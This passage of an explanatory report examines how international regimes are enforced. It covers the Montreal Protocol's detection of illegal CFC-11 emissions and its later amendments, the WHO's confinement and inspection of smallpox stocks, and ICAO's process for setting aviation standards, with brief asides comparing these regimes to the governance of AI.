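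CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so the treaty affects the climate more directly too, though its negotiators in 1987 were not trying to limit warming. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), which reports on the treaty's meetings, cites an estimate that the original controls will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050.

### The CFC-11 breach

The most serious known violation involved CFC-11, which manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. The treaty required all countries to end production by 2010, and governments had reported almost none since 2006.

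Scientists can check such reports because CFC-11 stays in the air for about half a century and spreads around the whole planet. Suppose, in round numbers, that the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes and sunlight destroys 2% of it, or 100,000 tonnes, each year. If the total falls by 50,000 tonnes in a year, new emissions must have added 50,000 tonnes. If it falls by only 37,000 tonnes, emissions must have been 63,000 tonnes. A slower decline therefore means higher emissions.

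In May 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported such a slowdown in *Nature*. The concentration of CFC-11 had declined at a constant rate from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, with an uncertainty of 5,000 tonnes either way.

The researchers tested whether the apparent increase could be explained by CFC-11 leaking from old foam, or by changes in the circulation of the stratosphere, which can affect measurements at the ground. Their more detailed simulations suggested that changes in the stratosphere might account for as much as half of it. But the gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened by 50%, which pointed to a source in the north, and in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with other industrial pollutants. Leaks from old stocks did not fit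 this pattern well, so Montzka's team concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again and not reporting it.

The global measurements could not show which country the emissions came from. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group based in London, contacted foam manufacturers in China. In July 2018 it reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had confirmed using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The New York Times also found evidence of its use in Shandong province. The interviews showed that an illegal market existed, but they covered only companies willing to talk, so they could not show how much CFC-11 the whole industry was using.

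In May 2019, Rigby and colleagues published better evidence on the quantity, using frequent measurements from two stations downwind of China, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When a plume of CFC-11 arrived, they traced the winds back to find where the air had come from, then worked out which pattern of emissions best matched all the plumes. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mostly from around Shandong and Hebei. It accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. The source of the rest remained unclear because large parts of the world have no station close enough to detect a local increase.

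The Chinese government doubted that foam makers could be responsible for so much CFC-11, but it inspected more than a thousand companies, prosecuted offenders, closed illegal production sites and set up new testing laboratories. It reported finding only small amounts of the chemical, far less than the atmospheric measurements implied.

The emissions nevertheless fell quickly. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the average for 2008–2012. A companion study found that emissions from eastern China had fallen sharply. Much of the illegally produced gas went into foam that will leak for decades. Montzka's team estimated that the illegal production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the gas held in foam. They expected the damage to the ozone layer to be limited if the decline in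 emissions lasted.

### Who enforced the ban?

The treaty's own compliance system did not discover the breach, because the figures China reported contained no obvious errors. The measurements came from national research agencies and university networks, which had been tracking these gases for their own research as well as to inform the treaty. A small trust fund under the Vienna Convention supports ozone observations, but the stations at Gosan and Hateruma were not there to meet an inspection requirement in the Protocol. A campaign group and journalists interviewed the manufacturers. Chinese officials carried out the raids and prosecutions under Chinese law.

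Still, the treaty helped in several ways. It made production of CFC-11 illegal everywhere, so the scientists only had to show that the emissions existed, not that they were harmful. Its expert panels could check for innocent explanations, such as leaks from old foam or gaps in the accounts. Its meetings gave other governments a regular occasion to question China in public, and the Multilateral Fund gave them financial leverage because it had paid for much of China's move away from CFCs. But the parties never formally found China in breach. Their decisions asked for more research and called on all parties to act, and nobody imposed trade restrictions.

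It is hard to say which pressure persuaded China to act. Rigby's team published its evidence after the inspections had begun, so the decline cannot be a response to that study alone. China had joined the treaty voluntarily, had taken money to comply and had little to gain from protecting small foam manufacturers. A government that wanted the production to continue might have reacted differently.

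Emissions started rising around 2013, but nobody published a clear warning until five years later. Emissions then fell within about a year. Slow detection was tolerable because the ozone layer responds to the total chlorine accumulated over decades. Detection also depended on a physical trace that spreads around the world, which a secret AI training run may not leave.

### Emissions that break no rule

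Ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals, are now a larger threat to the ozone layer's recovery than illegal CFC-11, although the companies that use them are obeying the treaty. The negotiators exempted feedstocks because factories convert nearly all of them into other substances. They assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that the industry would use less over time.

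Both assumptions were wrong. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts typical emissions at 3.6% of production. Feedstock use increased by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The two errors multiply. For every 1,000 tonnes of feedstock used in 2000, the original assumption implied 5 tonnes of emissions. By 2024, use had grown to 2,630 tonnes, and about 95 tonnes escape at a leakage rate of 3.6%.

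Reimann and colleagues projected ozone recovery to 2100 at the current leakage rate and at a rate of 0.5%. At the current rate, ozone in the mid-latitudes would recover 7 years later, with a range of 6 to 11. The projection depends on how much feedstock companies use in future. Governments could shorten the delay, since plants can capture more of the gas.

A party can comply fully and still slow the ozone layer's recovery. The non-compliance procedure cannot address this, because there is no violation to report. The parties would have to change the rules or agree on better control of emissions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that a negotiating group on feedstocks could not reach agreement in November 2025. Any tightening would affect large chemical industries that have relied on the feedstock exemption for decades.

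### Extending the treaty to a different problem

The parties have also added obligations for reasons other than protecting the ozone layer. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but can warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The ozone treaty had helped create the market for HFCs. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed in 2009 that the Protocol cover them, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). The parties did so in October 2016 by adopting the Kigali Amendment, which took effect in January 2019.

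The amendment requires a *phase-down*, so some use can continue indefinitely. Developing countries again have more time. India must freeze its production and consumption in 2028, cut them by 10% in 2032 and reach an 85% cut in 2047. The limits weight each gas by its effect on the climate, much as the original limits weight CFCs by their effect on ozone. If all countries make the cuts, they could avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. That estimate also depends on an assumption about what would happen otherwise, in this case that HFC use would keep growing.

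By late 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Kazakhstan and Ukraine were among the 22 that had not. Restrictions on HFC trade with countries outside the amendment do not begin until 2033, so most governments joined long before staying out could lose them any trade. Some may have joined because they expected the restrictions, but the Multilateral Fund and the prospect of a market for new refrigerants also gave governments reasons to join.

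The Kigali Amendment is good evidence that an established regime can take on a new problem without building new institutions. But HFCs were a convenient problem to add. They come from the same industry as CFCs and go into the same machines, officials can track them through the same kind of production and trade records, and alternatives were already becoming available. Even so, countries negotiated for seven years between the first proposals and the agreement.

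### The problems facing the parties in 2026

The new controls have exposed another gap between the emissions that governments report and estimates based on atmospheric measurements, this time for HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Over a century, HFC-23 warms the climate 14,800 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, and IISD notes that it stays in the air for 222 years. The Kigali Amendment requires parties to destroy it as far as practicable. Delegates argued heatedly about the discrepancy in emissions at their meetings in 2024 and 2025.

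The parties met again in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026. They asked the scientific panel for more analysis of HFC-23 and encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily. This was a weak response compared with the one to CFC-11. One difference is that HFC-23 comes from plants that operate legally, so regulators need to find out how much gas those plants fail to capture rather than find a secret factory. The amount may vary with the equipment and how carefully staff run it. Atmospheric measurements can show that total emissions are too high long before they show which plant is responsible.

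More stations would help, but the existing network is shrinking. The WMO warned in September 2026 that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). The parties in Kigali discussed new stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the global South, but adopted no decision because they could not agree on how host countries would operate them. If the next illegal factory opens in one of those regions, scientists may detect the global increase but be unable to trace its source.

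The parties also disagreed about money. The Ozone Secretariat confirms that they agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029. That is 28% less than the record $965 million for 2024–2026 reported in KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Only $360 million of the new package is new contributions, and the other $335 million is carried over from earlier funding.

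The secretariat calls this "continued and adequate support". Before the deal, allAfrica reported that the treaty's technology panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. The agreed sum covers 41 to 57% of that. The unspent money suggests that the fund could not use everything it had received, which makes the cut less alarming than it looks. But many developing countries face their first HFC reductions soon, and they accepted those obligations on the understanding that richer parties would pay the agreed extra costs. If the money runs short, some of them will have to delay projects or pay for the changes themselves.

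## How was the smallpox virus confined to two laboratories, and has the confinement held?

The ozone treaty regulates a worldwide industry, while the smallpox rules mainly cover virus stocks in two laboratories. The rules can be this narrow only because a vaccination campaign had already eliminated the virus from the human population. The World Health Assembly resolved in 1959 to eradicate smallpox, but little happened until 1966, when the disease killed two million people and the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a stronger effort. From 1967, health workers looked for outbreaks, isolated patients and vaccinated their contacts. The last person to catch smallpox naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977.

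The smallpox virus could be confined to laboratories partly because it has no animal host. Investigators looked into thousands of outbreaks in Africa and Asia and never traced one to an animal, according to *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter of the WHO's official history of the eradication campaign. The Rockefeller Foundation had joined an attempt to eradicate yellow fever in 1915, but this proved impossible because monkeys in the forests also carried that virus.

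### How laboratories gave up the virus

The campaign's expert advisers had defined eradication as the end of the illness, not the extinction of the virus, although some scientists wanted both. Once people stopped catching smallpox from one another, laboratories became the most obvious possible source of a new epidemic.

Two accidents had already shown the danger of keeping the virus in laboratories. In 1973 a worker at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine caught smallpox. She survived, but two visitors to the hospital where she was first admitted caught it and died. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, fell ill and died. Her mother also caught the disease but recovered, and no one is known to have had smallpox since.

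In *Smallpox stocks do not belong to the United States or Russia*, Hammond (2011), who campaigns for the virus's destruction, uses WHO documents from the period to trace how the organisation collected it. In 1976 the WHO asked member states to identify every laboratory that held the virus. It then asked each laboratory to destroy its stock or send it to a WHO collaborating centre, a national institution that works with the organisation. The Assembly supported this with three increasingly firm resolutions. In 1976 it urged laboratories to destroy stocks they did not need, in 1977 it endorsed a recommendation that only collaborating centres should keep the virus, and in 1978 it requested all other laboratories to destroy or transfer their stocks. By late 1978 every member state except Kampuchea (now Cambodia) had replied to the WHO.

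| Date | Known holders of the virus |
|---|---|
| Survey of the mid-to-late 1970s | 76 laboratories in total |
| November 1978 | 11 laboratories, then 10 after Japan sent its stock to the United States |
| 1981 | 4 countries: Britain, South Africa, the Soviet Union and the United States |
| 1982 | 3 countries, after Britain sent its collection to the United States |
| End of 1983 | 2 laboratories, after South Africa destroyed its stock |

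Most laboratories gave up the virus before Parker died. *Evaluation of smallpox vaccination policy* (Arita and Breman, 1979) counted at least 12 laboratories that still held it at about the time of the Birmingham infections, and reported a goal of no more than four by 1980. The Birmingham accident therefore sped up a process that was already well advanced and that the earlier deaths in London had helped to start.

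Few laboratories lost much by agreeing to give up the smallpox virus. Manufacturers did not need it to make the vaccine, which contains a related virus called vaccinia, and there were no longer any patients to study. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had the strongest military reasons to keep the virus, did not have to give it up. One collection stayed at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the other at a research institute in Moscow. In 1994 Russia moved its collection to VECTOR, a virology centre at Koltsovo in Siberia.

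The WHO's survey was voluntary. Chatham House's *Smallpox* (2011) points out that the survey could not rule out stocks that a government was hiding or a laboratory had forgotten.

### What the rules require

The World Health Assembly's smallpox resolutions do not legally bind governments. Under the WHO's constitution, the Assembly can adopt conventions, which bind the states that accept them, and regulations on certain subjects, which bind every member that does not opt out. Its other resolutions on health matters, including those on smallpox, are recommendations to governments. The Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002), for example, authorised "further, temporary, retention" of the virus at the two sites and asked the WHO's director-general to continue the inspections, but set no penalty for a government that refused to cooperate.

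Hammond thinks the Assembly has more power than this suggests. He argues that the stocks are an international resource that countries entrusted to the WHO, and that the Assembly can withdraw its permission to hold them at any time. The Assembly probably can withdraw permission, but it has no means of collecting the virus afterwards. His claim about ownership is also open to question. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999), the roughly 450 samples in Atlanta included the CDC's own and some from the US Army, as well as collections from Japan, the Netherlands and Britain.

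In 1999 the WHO set up an advisory committee, with members from all its regions, that assesses each proposal for research on live virus before the WHO's secretariat approves it. Ten ongoing projects passed this review in 2018, according to the WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). Scientists may do the work only in the maximum-containment laboratory at one of the two sites. A New York Times report, *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025), describes the WHO as able to refuse permission even though its role is officially advisory. That power depends on whether the American and Russian governments are willing to respect a refusal.

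Separate rules cover the virus's DNA, because researchers elsewhere use fragments of it. No laboratory outside the two sites may hold more than 20% of the genome, and laboratories that receive fragments may not pass them on. The WHO also prohibits genetically engineering the virus or trying to produce live virus from DNA. These rules too are recommendations, which the WHO wants governments to write into their own laws or safety guidelines, so a laboratory that ignores them may be breaking the law in one country but not in another.

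In 2007 the Assembly told the WHO to inspect both sites every two years and to publish the reports without sensitive details. Independent experts usually visit during annual maintenance, after staff have shut down and decontaminated the laboratory, according to the WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*. They can then enter areas that are hard to reach when scientists are handling live virus, but they do not see anyone at work.

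WHO (2018) describes a five-day inspection of the CDC in Atlanta in May 2017. The inspectors examined logbooks and stock records and watched archived video of staff moving material. The CDC let two of them into the store that holds its long-term samples. Two representatives of VECTOR attended as observers. The team found nothing that needed immediate correction, but it wanted trainers to sign the training records, and it had not received a fumigation protocol it had requested from the CDC. It gave the CDC 30 days from receiving the report to produce an action plan.

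Inspectors can judge from such a visit whether a site is storing its declared virus safely, but not whether the government has more elsewhere, because they visit only the declared site.

The inspection schedule has also slipped. The WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* include no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, a period that covers the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Publication can be slow too. The report on the May 2022 visit to Atlanta has a 2024 reference number.

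### Can a government refuse an inspection?

Either host government can refuse an inspection, because the laboratory is on its territory and the WHO has no power to enter without consent. The laboratories also have a say in how the WHO inspects them, since both had agreed to the protocol that the 2017 team used. No published rule sets out what would follow a refusal. The director-general could report it to the World Health Assembly, which could criticise the government or withdraw its authorisation to keep the virus, but neither step would remove the virus from the laboratory.

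The stronger deterrent is probably the risk of losing access to the other country's laboratory. CDC staff have taken part in inspections in Russia, and VECTOR staff have done so in Atlanta. A government that kept inspectors out would give the other an excuse to do the same. Thomas Frieden, a former CDC director, told the New York Times that the United States needs to belong to the WHO to inspect the Russian site. David Evans, a virologist who has twice inspected the CDC's smallpox laboratories, said that leaving the WHO might not make a leak more likely. He valued the cooperation mainly because it makes each side less suspicious that the other is doing illicit work.

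### What the American withdrawal changed

In January 2026, a year after giving notice, the Trump administration announced that the United States had completed its withdrawal from the WHO. The CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) gives as reasons the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and the political influence of its members. The US health department (HHS, 2026) says the country has ended its membership, its funding and its role in governing the organisation.

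It is less clear whether the United States has legally left WHO. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* notes that a departing country must give a year's notice and settle its debts first. The United States has refused to pay nearly $280 million it owes for 2024 and 2025. In its reply, WHO (2026) referred only to a "notification of withdrawal", which it said raised issues for its Executive Board to consider.

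In March 2026 Tim Kaine and 19 other U.S. senators (2026) asked the administration whether it still recognised the WHO's role in inspecting the American stock. They also asked how it would check that Russia was following the rules, and whether CDC staff could still join inspections there. They warned that if the United States stopped meeting its obligations, Russia might do the same.

The American site has remained open to inspectors. A WHO team visited Atlanta from 27 April to 1 May 2026, three months after the United States withdrew from the organization. According to WHO (2026), the team found no problem that required immediate correction and asked for a follow-up plan. The WHO still inspects the site under the 2007 resolution, but the United States no longer has a vote in the Assembly that passed it. The US government could end the inspections without breaking a treaty. It could have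 done so as a member too, but it had more to lose then.

Americans' future access to the Russian site is less certain. The WHO last inspected VECTOR in November 2025, before the United States' withdrawal from the WHO took effect, so on a two-year schedule the next visit is due in late 2027. If Russia then excluded CDC observers, American officials would have to rely on the WHO's reports.

### The dispute over destroying the last stocks

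The WHO's expert committee on smallpox and related viruses wanted the two remaining collections destroyed, but the World Health Assembly has never allowed it. In 1990 the committee recommended destruction by the end of 1993, once scientists had sequenced the DNA of representative strains. In 1994 it again recommended destruction, this time unanimously, and all but two members wanted it done by June 1996.

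| Year | Outcome at the Assembly |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Destroy the stocks in June 1999, if the Assembly confirms the decision that May |
| 1999 | Keep them for research until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | Keep them, with no fixed date for destruction |
| 2005 | Keep them for now |
| 2006 | No agreement on a new date |
| 2007 | Destroy them eventually; review the research in 2010 and return to the question in 2011 |
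| 2011 | Return to the question in 2014 |
| 2014 | No agreement on a date |
| 2016 | Return to the question in 2019 |
| 2019 | No date |
| 2024 | Keep them, with another review by 2029 |

The 2002 decision made retention the default. Earlier authorisations to keep the virus had time limits, but now it stays until the members agree by consensus that the research is finished, so the United States and Russia can prevent destruction by withholding their agreement. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, the 50% cut took effect automatically unless a large majority voted to stop it.

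The Assembly could vote instead of waiting for consensus. Jonathan Tucker, a historian of smallpox whose analysis Chatham House summarises, noted that it approved the intensified eradication campaign by majority vote in 1966. It has never decided the fate of the stocks this way, perhaps because Russia and the United States could ignore the result. In 2011 the two countries wanted to wait five years before setting a date for destroying the stocks, and Iran led the opposition, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, US Get to Keep Smallpox Stocks* (2011). The Assembly compromised on a three-year wait.

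Supporters of destroying the virus worry most about an accidental release. Most people born since 1980 have never been vaccinated against smallpox, so an escaped virus could spread quickly. Countries in Africa and Asia fear they would suffer most. Iran also argued that the stocks could fall into the wrong hands and that scientists could develop vaccines and drugs without live virus. An independent group that reviewed the research in 2010 partly agreed. It found no scientific or public health reason to keep the virus except to satisfy drug regulators.

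Destroying the official stocks might also make the rules easier to enforce. If no laboratory had permission to hold variola, nobody could lawfully possess it, and states could treat possession as a crime against humanity. Supporters of retention reply that states could outlaw unauthorised possession without destroying the official stocks.

Opponents of destroying the two known collections worry most about undeclared stocks. Destroying the known collections would not remove a hidden one, and scientists preparing for an attack could no longer test drugs on the real virus. Vaccination alone may not be enough, because the older vaccine can be dangerous for people with HIV or some skin conditions. Some scientists also objected to deliberately destroying a species and the information in its genes.

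The research led to tecovirimat, which American regulators approved in 2018 as the first drug for smallpox. *Committee on the current state of Research, Development, and Stockpiling of Smallpox* (Lewis, 2023) also reports a Russian drug and a Russian vaccine, both licensed in late 2022. Doctors have used drugs from the programme against mpox, a related disease that people still catch. But there are no smallpox patients to test treatments on, so it is uncertain how well these drugs would work in a smallpox outbreak.

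Each success also removes a reason to keep the virus. In 2018 most members of the WHO's advisory committee saw no need for live virus in developing safer vaccines, beyond studies already approved, and members disagreed about its use for diagnostic tests. Most still wanted it for work on antiviral drugs, especially a second one that worked differently from tecovirimat. American regulators approved such a drug, brincidofovir, in 2021. Yet according to the WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee has since advised by consensus keeping the virus, partly because the research may help with mpox.

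The research programme was supposed to be short. In 1995 advisers to the US government proposed three to five years of work. They said that if the government could not give it enough priority to finish in that time, this would suggest that neither the research nor the virus was needed. In its 2012 *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, the People's Health Movement complained that the number of projects was rising when it should have been falling towards zero. New questions, such as those about mpox, can be worth studying, but the two countries that hold the virus and do the research can also block the consensus needed to end the research.

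Even if the United States and Russia agreed to destroy their stocks and inspectors watched staff destroy every listed sample, neither country could be sure that the other had listed them all. Before the 2014 World Health Assembly, The Independent predicted that the conflict over Ukraine would increase suspicion between them.

### Has the virus stayed in the two laboratories?

The Soviet Union, one of the two governments the WHO had trusted with the virus, committed the most serious known breach. It ran a secret biological weapons programme, partly through a network of laboratories called Biopreparat. VECTOR belonged to this network, according to Wikipedia's *State Research Center of Virology and Biotechnology VECTOR*.

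Defectors revealed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989 and described the network to British intelligence. In January 1991 British and American officials visited VECTOR. David Kelly, one of the British visitors, later recalled that a technician had mentioned work on smallpox and that more senior staff had then denied it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, moved to the United States in 1992 and later said publicly that the Soviet military had stockpiled tonnes of the virus for use in weapons.

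Some of Alibek's claims rest mainly on his own word, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological programme. If VECTOR had live smallpox virus in 1991, it was breaking the WHO's rules, because the authorised Soviet collection was in Moscow until VECTOR took it over in 1994.

The WHO's survey and inspections did not expose the programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, which had banned such work since 1975, had no inspectors to look for it. According to the New York Times report, an American intelligence assessment concluded that Russia probably still hides some of the virus for military use. Outsiders cannot judge the evidence for this, and WHO inspectors could not confirm or refute it by examining VECTOR's declared samples.

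The United States also had an undeclared stock, though by accident. In 2014 government scientists found old vials in a storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health, near Washington. Some were labelled variola, and staff suspected that others contained it. Of the 16 vials sent for testing, six held live virus. Nobody in charge of the stocks had known that the virus was still outside the authorised laboratories three decades after the consolidation was supposedly complete.

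Officials handled the discovery properly. They moved the vials securely to the CDC, where staff tested them and then destroyed them in front of WHO witnesses. Nobody is known to have caught the disease. Still, a survey that relies on laboratories to report what they hold will miss anything they have forgotten, and other old freezers may contain similar vials.

In September 2019, a gas cylinder exploded during renovation work at VECTOR, starting a fire and burning a worker. Russian officials said the room had contained no dangerous biological material, and there is no evidence that any virus escaped. But outsiders had to rely largely on the Russian account, because the WHO had last inspected the site seven months earlier and did not inspect it again for another four years.

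### Why controlling the samples is no longer enough

In 2016 the WHO's advisory committee heard that scientists had made horsepox virus, a relative of variola, from synthetic DNA. Evans, the virologist who had inspected the CDC, led the team. A journal published the work in January 2018. Horsepox is not smallpox, but the work showed that a virus of this kind could be made again even if every sample were destroyed or locked up.

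The original rules covered physical stocks of the virus, so the WHO could reduce the number of holders by having each one destroy its stock or hand it over. A group that made its own virus would not need to get it from Atlanta or Koltsovo, and inspectors at those sites could not detect this. A WHO advisory group had already concluded in 2015 that the risk of smallpox returning had increased.

Limits on possession still reduce accidents and theft, but they now need support from national laws on synthetic DNA and from the companies that make it to order. The WHO updated its DNA recommendations in 2016 for this reason, but enforcement depends on each government. AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, pose a similar problem because people can copy them and send them as files.

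Supporters of keeping the virus stocks say that synthesis makes an attack more likely and research on treatments more urgent. Supporters of destroying them say that the world already has enough vaccines, drugs and tests, and that synthesis makes it more important to ban all possession of the virus, natural or synthetic.

The People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication* adds that destruction in 1996 would have prevented the problem, because nobody had sequenced the virus by then. This is doubtful, because the 1990 plan was to sequence representative strains before destroying the virus. Scientists would then keep the knowledge without the danger, which made sense when they could not turn a sequence back into a virus.

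### How much did the rules achieve?

Smallpox is absent mainly because of the eradication campaign. The stockpile rules protect against one remaining danger, the escape or theft of the virus from a known laboratory.

Confining the virus to two laboratories probably reduced the danger of an outbreak considerably. As an invented example, suppose each laboratory holding the virus has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outbreak each year. With 76 laboratories, the chance of at least one outbreak in 40 years is 1 − 0.999^(76 × 40), or about 95%. With two laboratories, it is 1 − 0.999^(2 × 40), or about 8%.

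This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because many of the 76 would have lost interest in smallpox anyway and some might have thrown their samples away. But laboratory infections killed people in London and Birmingham within five years, and nobody is known to have caught smallpox from a laboratory since 1978.

The rules did much less to restrain governments that wanted the virus. The United States and Russia made real concessions by accepting inspections and outside review of their research, but both kept their stocks. The Soviet Union also built smallpox weapons while taking part in the WHO's system.

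## How do states regulate civil aviation together?

States write safety rules together under the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), known as the Chicago Convention, but each state enforces them separately. Governments chose this arrangement after rejecting several far more ambitious ones.

### From Paris to Chicago

In October 1919, the Allied powers of the First World War agreed the first general treaty on flying in Paris. It recognised each state's sovereignty over the air above its territory and created a commission to maintain common technical rules. National laws soon reflected the treaty. *Walking the Line* (Seyer, 2015) traces how international considerations shaped Canada's first civil aviation rules in 1920. But the United States never ratified the Paris treaty, and in 1928 it signed a separate one in Havana with other American states.

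Sovereignty did not reassure people who feared bombing. An air force could convert large airliners into bombers, so banning only military aircraft would not remove the danger. Campaigners in Britain usually linked a proposal to put civil aviation under international control with one to create an international air force, according to *World police for world peace* (2009). Around the time of the 1932 disarmament conference in Geneva, some campaigners wanted states to hand over their bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations, the predecessor of the UN. The League would run its own airline and use its air force to enforce international law, while states kept only light aircraft, according to *Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi, 2021).

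Governments never accepted this. The idea survived into the Second World War and influenced Article 45 of the UN Charter, but the UN never formed an air force.

When delegates met in Chicago in November 1944, they argued mainly about trade. American factories had built transport aircraft during the war while British ones concentrated on fighters and bombers, so American airlines stood to dominate an open market. The United States wanted airlines to be free to fly between all countries that opened their own markets in return, and wanted an international body to have authority over technical matters only. Britain wanted governments to share out the traffic and set minimum fares. Canada proposed an international authority that would decide which airlines flew each route, how often and at what price. New Zealand's plan, which Australia supported, went furthest. It called for a single world airline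 that all the participating countries would own and staff, according to ATAG's *A global airline and the visionary spirit behind the Chicago Convention* (2024).

These plans mixed ideals with commercial interests. Zaidi (2021) argues in *Wings for Peace* that British supporters of a strong international body also hoped it would stop American airlines from expanding worldwide. Most American internationalists sided with their own aviation industry and called for "freedom of the air".

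The Americans, British and Canadians negotiated privately for a week but could not agree on how freely an airline could pick up passengers in one foreign country and carry them to another. Roosevelt appealed twice to Churchill, who told his delegation to complete only the technical arrangements. Since then, governments have mostly settled routes and fares in bilateral agreements.

The technical committees did much better, with ten subcommittees drafting 188 pages of rules in a few weeks on subjects such as radio communication, airworthiness, air traffic control and licensing. These rules were easier to agree on because sharing a set of signals did not mean giving up passengers to a rival. The regime that people now cite as a precedent therefore covers the parts of aviation where governments' interests largely coincided. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), an essay reviewing Zaidi's book, counts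 international control of aviation as a failure that left "more modest oversight".

The Chicago Convention kept the principle, agreed in Paris, that each state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace (Article 1). Sovereignty prevented the creation of a world regulator, but it also let every government keep foreign airlines out. Under Article 6, an airline needs a country's permission to run a scheduled international service into it.

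### How a safety rule becomes law

Article 37 commits states to work towards "the highest practicable degree" of uniformity in their aviation rules, and instructs ICAO to adopt standards to that end. ICAO now manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices. A recommended practice is something ICAO considers desirable, so a state's duty to apply it is weaker than its duty to apply a standard.

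The language test for pilots and air traffic controllers shows how the system works. In November 1996 a Saudi airliner and a Kazakh aircraft collided near Delhi, killing all 349 people on the two planes. The Kazakh crew had descended below the height the controller had assigned them, and the investigation raised concerns about their English. ICAO already had rules on using English over the radio, but no common test of how well pilots and controllers spoke it. In 1998 its Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, asked for stronger requirements.

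A new standard usually goes through these steps:

1. A state, an ICAO body or an international organisation reports a problem. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists accident reports among the sources of proposals.
2. The Air Navigation Commission, a group of technical experts nominated by states, approves the work. It normally does so through a "job card" that describes the task, according to IFATCA's *Making SARPs*, an account by the air traffic controllers' international federation.
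3. A panel of government and industry specialists drafts the rule. The Commission reviews it and asks all member states for comments.
4. ICAO's Council, its elected governing body, votes on the rule. Adoption needs two-thirds of the Council, or 27 of its 40 seats.
5. Member states have three months to object. The rule fails if a majority of them, now 97 of 193, register disapproval.
6. The rule takes effect about four months after adoption. States normally have another four months before they must apply it, according to ICAO.

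A proposal typically takes about two years to be adopted. The language test took longer. The Council adopted it in March 2003 and gave existing pilots and controllers until March 2008 to pass. They had to reach level 4 on a six-level scale, which means they can communicate effectively on work-related subjects and handle an unexpected turn of events.

ICAO does not examine anyone itself, so each government had to write the test into its own law and decide who could run it, how to record the results on a licence and when people had to retake it. Pilots had to obey the national rule, and their regulator could suspend their licence if they did not.

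Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard without anyone's permission if it "finds it impracticable to comply" or considers a different rule necessary. The state must give ICAO "immediate notification" of the difference, and the Council then informs all other states. For a changed standard, the Convention allows sixty days from adoption to give notice, while ICAO's current timetable sets the deadline at one month before the rule applies. Parties to the Montreal Protocol cannot opt out of an adjustment this way.

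Filing a difference still has consequences. If a pilot's licence falls short of the standard, Article 39 requires the shortcomings to be listed on it. Article 40 then bars the pilot from flying internationally without permission from each country entered. By 2007 many states were not ready for the language test, so the Assembly urged governments to waive the permission requirement for up to three years for pilots whose states had published a plan to catch up, which in effect gave those states until 2011.

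The arrangement depends on states reporting honestly. A government that has filed no difference may be applying the standard, or it may not have checked whether it is. States cannot opt out of the international rules of the air over the high seas, where the rules apply directly under Article 12.

ICAO can change its technical rules much faster than the treaty itself. An amendment signed in 2016 to enlarge the Council from 36 to 40 states took effect only on 12 June 2026, according to ICAO's *International Civil Aviation Organization convenes extraordinary Assembly*. It needed ratification by 128 states, CAPA's *ICAO to elect four additional Council member states in Nov-2026* (2026) reports. New cockpit standards don't need that many ratifications, so the rules have not fallen decades behind the aircraft.

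### Why ICAO licenses no aircraft and fines no airline

Articles 31 and 32 of the Convention make the state where an aircraft is registered responsible for its airworthiness certificate and its crew's licences. ICAO calls implementing its standards a "sovereign regulatory responsibility" of national authorities. It cannot close a country's airspace, shut down a route or condemn an airline for poor safety, according to Global Issues' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (2021). Impactpool's *ICAO* compares it to INTERPOL, which is not an international police force.

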